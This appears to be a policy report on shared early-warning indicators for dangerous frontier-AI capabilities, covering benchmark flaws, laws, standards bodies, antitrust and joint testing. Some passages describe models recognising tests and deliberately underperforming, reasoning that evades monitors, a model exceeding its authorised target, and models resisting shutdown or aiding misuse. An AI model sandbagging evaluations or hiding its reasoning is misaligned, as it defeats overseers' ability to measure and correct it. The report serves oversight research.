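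Developers can also train a model for a test without seeing the answers, by using similar tasks. FrontierMath allows a partial check on whether access to a test raises scores, because OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25 per cent on those problems and 55 per cent on the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, the reverse of what leakage would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions, and the model scored 52 per cent where OpenAI had the solutions and 42 per cent where it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison therefore gives no clear sign that access helped, but it would not detect practice on similar problems, which could raise both scores.

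On tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer may instead want a low score, because it lets the developer avoid expensive safeguards. The developer could train a model to fail or refuse the kind of task in the test while leaving related skills intact.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice from the wording of a task or an artificial environment that it is probably in a test, and then behave differently. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. The effect on a score depends on how often this happens. If *r* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, then:

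measured score = (1 − *r*) × ordinary score + *r* × score after recognition

Suppose two models would each complete 40 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks in ordinary use, and each fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test. If the first recognises the test in 10 per cent of runs and the second in 60 per cent, they score 36 and 16 per cent respectively. A trigger at 20 per cent would fire only for the first model, although both are equally dangerous. If both recognised the test equally often and reacted in the same way, their scores would be too low, but the comparison would still be fair.

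Test scores can also be too high, because a model that recognises a test may try harder than usual, or look for the scoring system and exploit it.

Testers can't easily correct for a model's recognition that it is being tested, because they have to infer this partly from its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. METR had warned in June that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. In one of OpenAI's later tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Either better behaviour or better recognition of the test would explain this result. METR argues that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule out the second explanation.

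### When everyone relies on one test

A shared test can also have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and any test has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that hides the danger. On average, one model in five escapes detection whether the developers share a test or not, but the misses fall differently:

| | Five separate tests | One shared test |
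|---|---|---|
| At least one developer misses the danger | 67% | 20% |
| All five miss it | 0.03% | 20% |

When developers share a test, each one is less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but they are far more likely to all miss it together. If they use separate tests, one developer's alarm could lead the others to check their own models again, provided they hear about it.

Using several indicators for each risk makes it less likely that all developers miss the same danger. If two shared tests each miss it 20 per cent of the time and their flaws are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, at least one will do so 19 per cent of the time. The tests also have to work differently, because similar tests can share flaws. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both drew their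 tasks from real software projects, and both included test cases that rejected correct solutions.

Private test sets that change regularly, such as OpenAI's private version of ExploitBench described earlier, make leaks less likely. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original and 39.0 per cent on the private version, while Sol scored 78.5 and 5.5 per cent. Leaked answers could explain part of the drop, but the new tasks may simply be harder. Testers can put two editions on a common scale by running older models on both, as OpenAI did with Sol, but a trigger would still need a new value for each edition. Keeping tasks private also means fewer people can find mistakes in them.

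Some tests use unsolved problems, so there are no answers to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematics problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and required proofs that a computer can check. Astra scored 3 per cent. A cyber test could similarly use software with no known flaws, though any success would produce a real and possibly dangerous exploit. Nobody could responsibly test a model on an unsolved problem in biological weapons.

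A neutral body that ran every model itself could remove many of the differences in harness, budget and marking, but it would still have to record changes to its own methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that the organisation significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so earlier results may not be comparable with later ones. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that the organisation adjusted several models' scores in January 2026 after finding faults in two problems.

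Outside testers aren't necessarily independent either. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its report. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it cautions that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a comparable result should disclose

Some organisations already publish much of what readers need to compare results. ARC Prize labels each score with its harness, and Epoch AI publishes the instructions it gives models, token limits, code and corrections. Developers' own announcements can be less clear. TNW reports, citing Fortune, that OpenAI changed five figures after it published Astra's results. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83 per cent, which would correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a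 few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised OpenAI for not stating how many items one of its tests contained.

For a dangerous-capability test, these practices and the cases above suggest that developers should disclose:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active;
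- the harness, including its tools, instructions and memory settings, and how much work went into improving it;
- the token or money budget, the reasoning setting and the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best result;
- the number of tasks and runs, with an interval for the uncertainty;
- the rules for marking refusals and cheating, with the score under other reasonable rules;
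- the edition of the test, its known flaws, and who had access to the tasks or answers before the test;
- any signs that the model recognised the test, and whether testers could read its reasoning;
- who ran and paid for the test, who could block publication, and what has changed since the first published result.

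## Who could set and enforce a shared set of indicators?

As of early December 2026, no law, regulator or industry body appears to prescribe a common early-warning indicator for frontier AI. But several laws require developers to have thresholds, and both governments and companies have proposed going further.

### Laws that leave the threshold to the developer

The European Union has the most detailed requirement. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Developers may choose another, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the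 model has not yet reached.

Under this last condition, a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one, so there is always a warning threshold that its current model has not reached. The code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

But each developer chooses its own tiers. Suppose two developers each have a model that completes the 32-step simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 runs. One sets its next tier at 9 of 10 runs, and the other sets it at a successful attack on a network with active defenders. Both companies comply, because both tiers are measurable and neither model has reached its next tier, but their next warnings could come many months apart.

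Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office receives the developers' frameworks and their reports on individual models, so it can compare tiers that the public sees only in part. It could also press companies to bring those tiers closer together.

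California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not which test result counts as a warning. A developer that does not follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

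The penalty gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it can also favour companies that make vague ones. Suppose one company promises to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack in 2 of 30 runs. Another promises to do so once it judges the model's help to attackers "significant". Both companies' models then complete the attack in 5 of 30 runs, and neither company strengthens its safeguards. California's attorney general could prove the first company's breach from the test log, but would have to dispute the second company's judgement to prove the other. If the chances of proving the breaches were 80 and 10 per cent respectively (invented figures), the first company's expected penalty would be $800,000 and the second's $100,000 for the same conduct.

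SB 53 limits this problem a little. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification. The fines are also small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may matter more to them. Still, a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague word like "significant" to a number like "2 of 30". If the law required a common indicator, no company could reduce its legal exposure by choosing looser words.

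New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has each large developer write and publish its own framework. It generally requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois adds audits from 2028. Audits should make it harder for developers to ignore clear commitments. But an auditor who checks a developer's conduct only against its own framework cannot tell whether the same result would have counted as a warning under a rival's.

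### Where the law has aligned the categories

Laws have had more effect on which risks companies track. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, which addresses its legal duties, has tiers for manipulation, most likely because of the code.

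Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but the compliance framework it had published for California two months earlier covers them, because SB 53 counts certain AI-driven cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk.

Legislators can evidently get competing companies to track the same dangers even when their own policies differ. As a side effect, each company now has a voluntary policy and one or more compliance documents. These don't always cover the same risks, so anyone comparing developers has to read all of them.

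### Proposals for a regulator with its own standards

Some newer proposals would let a public body choose the standard. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, published on 7 October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model. The plan would allow for a common threshold, but it is only a proposal, and senators had just left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

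Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and create a regulator to enforce them. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and follow standards as they change, or face "significant penalties". The government has not yet decided which companies and models the rules would cover. It published the plan with recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

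Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants legislation. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* summarises his five principles, which include risk assessments before training and deployment, government-approved tests, and outside audits that could block a model. Companies could train or deploy more capable systems only if they met corresponding safety standards. Amodei would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", which would help with the unknown harnesses and hidden reasoning described in the previous section. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could be stricter.

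One of Amodei's ideas, which needs no agreed test score, is to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. If a developer otherwise needed four months to build each successor, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. Anthropic is introducing such a wait experimentally. The rule avoids most disputes over how to measure the pace of AI research, but it would slow harmless and dangerous models equally, and a regulator would need access to internal records to check whether staff had followed it.

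### What industry bodies can do

Developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and other developers joined later. It has mostly standardised vocabulary and method: how to write a threat scenario, what kinds of threshold exist, and which benchmarks members cite. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's published advice does not set an indicator value at which every member must react. Its members fund it, and it has no power to punish them.

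Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed their talks in September 2026, about two months after a working group formed. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

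*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body whose name is still tentative. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unsettled. Claims that it had already launched circulated in early October, but the three companies do not seem to have confirmed them by early December.

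The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, as their model. FINRA is a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, but its authority comes from federal law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

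The planned AI body would initially have none of this support. A developer could stay out, or leave if a standard became too expensive, and an expelled company would at worst suffer damage to its reputation. According to Stan, the three companies first wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Other developers may not join. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

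A voluntary body could still be useful for measurement. It could set the harness, token budget and number of runs for a test, and certify auditors who know how to apply them. Customers and insurers might then insist on certification. But the body would be a poor judge of how strict the trigger should be, because the companies that fund it would also face the consequences of each warning.

Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have signed a separate agreement with the White House. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it voluntary and considers it a path towards self-regulation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines agreed on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model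 safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each is to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The agreement therefore has more members, including Meta, than the planned authority. But the standards CNA describes cover internal controls, such as keeping models out of systems they should not enter, and set no common level of dangerous capability. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending the client.

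### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI proposed a shared measure of its own in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The calculation looks at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

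log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. The table uses approximate values from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and assumes natural logarithms. Its last column gives the geometric average.

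| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

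Perplexity has advantages as an early sign. A developer can measure it during training, long before anybody could use the model in an attack. Nobody has to mark answers or decide what counts as cheating. Developers also train their models to lower it, so a company that kept it artificially high to avoid a limit would probably make its product worse.

A common limit would mean little, however, unless companies also measured log-perplexity the same way. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000-character passage. The first splits it into 250 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.80, and the second splits it into 200 tokens with an average of 1.00. Both models predict the passage equally well, since 250 × 0.80 and 200 × 1.00 both equal 200. But if developers had to stop when their average fell below 0.90, only the first would have to. Dividing the total by characters instead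 of tokens solves this, because both models then score 0.20.

The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its models on held-out parts of its internal code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors. A developer whose training data resembles the test text would also get a better score without having a more capable model. A neutral tester would need a private collection of text that no company had trained on and access to each model's probabilities.

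Perplexity also doesn't reflect anything developers do after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score about the same, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them alike. But GPT-5.5 could complete the 32-step attack, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 more than a year before any model was known to have done so.

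A given perplexity also doesn't correspond to a known danger. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. OpenAI's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 will be a useful test of whether anyone can predict this now. Pachocki acknowledges several of the weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

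He proposes that developers go beyond warning signs and agree on limits that they are "committed to not crossing" until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out its two principles. The first is that limits on how capable AI may become relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards to pass each threshold. The initial threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

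This partly reverses the usual safety framework, in which a capability result determines how strong the safeguards must be, because the quality of oversight now determines how capable a model may become. Developers could make the first check measurable by planting known misbehaviour in a model's work and counting how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor caught all of 100 representative cases, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 3 per cent of such cases. It could still miss misbehaviour that a model hides in ways the testers did not anticipate.

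Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Vanguard USA found no reports of another developer agreeing to Pachocki's idea. Without an answer on enforcement, each company still has an incentive to be lenient while its rivals are strict.

### What competition law allows

An agreement between rivals to stop at a common limit may also be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. Courts usually tolerate technical and safety standards, because these can help customers compare products. They are much more suspicious of agreements between competitors to supply less or delay a product. The table gives a rough ranking for frontier developers.

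| What rivals share or agree | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test designs, harnesses and scoring rules | Low | They help outsiders compare models and leave each company free to compete |
| Software flaws and attackers' methods | Low | Defenders need this information, and it reveals little about business plans |
| Results of released models | Low to moderate | Results become sensitive if they reveal future plans |
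| Scores and release dates of unreleased models | High | Each company could adjust its own launch to its rivals' plans |
| A joint pause or limit on capability | Highest | It directly restricts what companies develop and sell |

A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers and rejected the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers who agreed to delay their models could probably distinguish their case, since they would be limiting a specific danger and not competition on price, but no court has tested that argument for frontier AI.

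Encouragement from officials offers little protection either. In 1940 the same court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices on the grounds that government officials knew about it and went along with it, because Congress had not authorised it. The White House agreement of 2026 is voluntary, so a company could not safely treat it as permission for a joint pause. OpenAI's stated reason for shared rules, that cautious developers should not fall behind, could also raise concerns under competition law, because it implies that the rules are meant to prevent rivals from gaining customers by moving faster.

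Developers probably don't need an antitrust waiver to share a common test, or a floor that obliges each company to look more closely and choose its own safeguards. They would be wise to get legal protection before agreeing to a limit on capability, a joint pause or a boycott of companies that refuse to join. Congress could grant an exemption. For more limited protection, companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

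FINRA's link to government also matters for antitrust, because courts have held that securities law can displace antitrust law where the Securities and Exchange Commission actively supervises the conduct. An AI body without government oversight could not use that defence. A US law from 2004 reduces the damages that standards organisations may have to pay, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part. It also requires the organisation to be open and balanced, so a body run by three of the largest developers might not qualify.

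### Reporting early findings in confidence

Developers can avoid many of these problems by reporting to a government institute instead of to one another, as Pistillo and Stix propose for precursor capabilities. An institute receiving reports from several companies could notice that two models had developed the same skill within weeks of each other, without showing either company the other's results.

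O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a process for reporting dangerous capabilities, modelled on how researchers report software flaws to the people who can fix them before the public finds out. A developer or outside tester that found a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator, who would assess the report and pass it to the agencies that could prepare a defence. For a cyber capability, for example, those agencies might warn power grid operators while the model was still unreleased. A shared indicator would help the coordinator decide which reports are urgent.

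Parts of a system for setting and enforcing shared indicators already exist. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI institute access to major new models before release. The UK AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models on its own simulated network, so it is the closest thing to a common measuring body for cyber risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the state keeps these summaries confidential.

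An institute can work quickly because it receives findings before the public does, but most of its access is voluntary. If it criticised a developer harshly, the developer could give it less time with the next model. Funding can also make an institute dependent on developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic may end up paying for most of the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. The public cannot check a confidential warning or see whether anyone acted on it.

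Developers may also hesitate to report if officials could use the information against them. Piper Alderman points out that Australia's announcement does not mention limits on how the government may use companies' incident reports, though the accompanying review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. For early-warning indicators, a reasonable compromise would protect developers that promptly report a threshold crossing and penalise those that conceal one.

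### International channels

A national regulator can't easily control a model that a company develops abroad and offers for download. Governments have so far responded mostly with declarations, including the Seoul commitments. On 22 September 2026, according to Stan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the world needed national and international standards.

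The UK wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was due to outline his ideas at a meeting later in December. On 4 December, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others present, King Charles launched voluntary principles under which developers would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not intended to shape future regulation.

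An international agreement could bring in Chinese developers, which neither California nor a US industry body can easily do. Cantwell proposes a secure line between the United States and China for serious incidents. Such a line could carry warnings even if the two governments never agreed on a test, but the recipient would have to interpret each warning without knowing how the other side had measured the danger.

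### Independence, speed, access and sanctions

None of these routes is strong in every respect. The ratings below are rough judgements, as of early December 2026, of how each works or would work.

| Route | Independence from developers | Speed of setting or changing an indicator | Access to unreleased models | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, California and New York laws | High | Slow | Mostly through developers' reports | Fines |
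| Proposed regulators in Australia and the US | High | Unknown, as neither exists yet | Independent testing | Penalties in Australia; pre-release audits in the US plan |
| Frontier Model Forum | Low | Fast if members agree | What members choose to share | None |
| Planned standards authority | Low, unless outsiders control its board | Potentially fast | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Government AI institutes | Fairly high | Fast | Early, but mostly voluntary | None |
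| International forums | High | Slow | None | None |

Quick updates and penalties are the hardest features to combine. A law that named The Last Ones as its test could be out of date before it took effect, because models saturate new tests quickly. The law could instead require developers to use the current edition of an indicator that a technical body maintains. The legislature would decide how cautious the trigger should be and set the penalties for a breach, while the technical body would replace saturated tests. An institute such as the UK's would be better suited to maintaining the indicator than a body owned by developers, although companies would have to help it build tests that reflect their newest models.

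California's SB 53 already provides a limited way to enforce shared indicators. It requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the Forum, the planned authority or a government institute published a common indicator, developers would have to consider it when they next revised their frameworks. They could decline to use it, but a company that promised to use it would risk a penalty if it ignored the result.

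## Has sharing indicators improved oversight?

No developer is yet bound by a common early-warning indicator, so nobody can directly observe the effects of one. Joint tests, developers' responses to similar results, and the experience of two older industries offer partial evidence on three claims.

| Claim about shared indicators | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| They make results comparable | Independent teams test the same model by the shared procedure and get the same result, apart from chance |
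| They change what developers do | After a shared warning, a developer delays, restricts or protects a model that it would otherwise have released as planned |
| They reduce harm | Incidents become rarer or less severe than they would have been without the shared warning |

Developers could receive perfectly comparable warnings and ignore them, or respond with safeguards that don't stop attackers.

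### Government institutes test the same model

In autumn 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9 per cent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. When the institutes compared their code and logs, they found that they had set different token limits and extracted the model's answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, so more than 60 per cent of the errors it had first counted came from its test setup.

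On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK measured 73.3 per cent, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The scores differed because of deliberate choices in method, as the US institute had the model reason step by step and spent more time improving its prompts. If the institutes had agreed on a trigger at 80 per cent, only the US result would have set it off. Shared debugging can't close this kind of gap, because closing it requires testers to agree on how hard they will try to raise the score.

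Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise on testing in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The third exercise came closer to a dangerous-capability indicator. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and Intercode (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). They first used a common baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied the settings.

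Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, and making more than five attempts per task added little certainty. Neither setting would suit every test, since newer models kept improving with larger token budgets on the 32-step simulated attack. Seah and colleagues therefore advise testers to first find a suitable limit for a comparable model. They also found faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, which may have lowered the scores.

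Even the write-up is inconsistent about which model did worse at higher temperature settings, which make output more random. The detailed analyses name Model E, but the list of key findings names Model F, as does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. This is probably an accidental swap of names, but a similar error in a shared procedure would reach everyone who used it.

Another part of the exercise tested how AI agents handled fraud and sensitive information. Two AI models that marked the agents' conduct disagreed with human markers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases respectively, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. A shared indicator that relied on automatic marking would need regular human checks.

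An institute that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented roles of all ten member institutes in the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from marking answers to designing tasks, but the records don't show it running a model. The US helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the third.

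The work has continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which covers 12 routine tasks such as setting up a new employee.

Together, the exercises support the claim about comparability, provided testers share their code and logs as well as the name of the test. They provide little evidence about developers' behaviour, because the institutes were studying methods and did not name the models in the third exercise, and no developer had promised to act on the results.

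### Two models in April 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both completed the 32-step attack in some of AISI's runs. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, added safeguards, offered a trusted-access programme and published its test results. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often than GPT-5.5 and solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the companies responded differently because only OpenAI had a threshold, and they use the two releases to argue for a common minimum standard.

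Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and maintainers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Under the release multipliers that Anterola and colleagues assume, Anthropic's release was the more cautious, even though Anthropic was the company without a threshold.

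The case therefore shows that the rules differed, not that Anthropic was less careful. A rule would still have been useful, because Anthropic could have opened access to Mythos Preview the following week without breaking any commitment on cyber risk, and outsiders had no published criterion for judging its decision.

The case also does not show that a common floor would have changed either company's conduct. Both models would have triggered the floor, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but both companies had already taken precautions. A better test would be a case where a shared warning led a developer to change its plans to release a similar model with few restrictions, for example as a free download, but no such case seems to be on record.

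### Rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company used its own in-house tests, with some external safeguards switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Most of Anthropic's tests concerned tendencies, such as flattering users, trying to avoid being shut down, or helping with misuse.

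Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The exercise showed that competitors can give each other access and publish unflattering results, but it did not create a common scale because the two companies ran different tests. If one found a problem in 10 per cent of its scenarios and the other in 20 per cent, the difference might reflect harder scenarios rather than a worse model.

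The tests' effect on later models is unclear. When OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August, it noted that GPT-5, launched since the tests, had improved substantially on problems such as flattery and false statements. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so OpenAI had probably done much of that work before them. To show an effect, the companies would have to record which finding led to which change, then repeat the tests on their next models. They do not seem to have published a second round by early December 2026.

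### Scoring every framework on the same criteria

Outsiders can also compare what developers promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, later revised), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each criterion, they gave every company a score from 0 to 100 per cent, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

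Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

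The scores measure written commitments, so a company that broke detailed promises could score higher than a careful company with a brief policy. Rankings also depend on the scorer. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch gave them 5 and 20 because it considered more than the frameworks. SaferAI disclosed in the study that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

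There is no good evidence that such scores have changed practice. During the assessment, xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final version that was weaker in several places. For example, it changed "would" to "may" in a number of commitments, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI's Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's values on cyber tests. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4's results, but publishing them evidently did not bind the company to keep them.

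Anthropic's 2026 revision, which loosened its promise to pause, came with a long public explanation. The explanation made the change easier to judge, but SaferAI's score could not prevent it. SaferAI hopes that public comparison will push companies to improve, and it plans to keep its method fixed so that others can track progress. Its first assessment, in 2024, covered a wider range of documents, so a change in a company's score since then could be due to the change in method. A later round would also need to check what companies do in practice, since the easiest way to raise a score is to rewrite the policy.

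### Banks assess the same portfolio

Banking supervisors have tried something similar. Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are. When two banks reported different risk levels, outsiders could not tell whether their assets differed or only their models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators and central banks set international standards, separated the two explanations by having banks assess the same assets.

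For the Committee's January 2013 report on trading risk, 15 banks ran 26 hypothetical portfolios through their models. Capital requirements for the most diversified portfolio ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, partly because supervisors had imposed different multipliers on the models' results. In the Committee's July 2013 study of lending, 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. The study found that differences in practice could move an outlier's capital ratio 2 percentage points above or below a 10 per cent benchmark, although most banks were closer together.

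AI developers could copy this design by having each company's evaluation team test the same open-weight model and state which of the company's own thresholds the model reaches. Unlike the institutes' exercises, this would show differences in the companies' verdicts as well as their scores.

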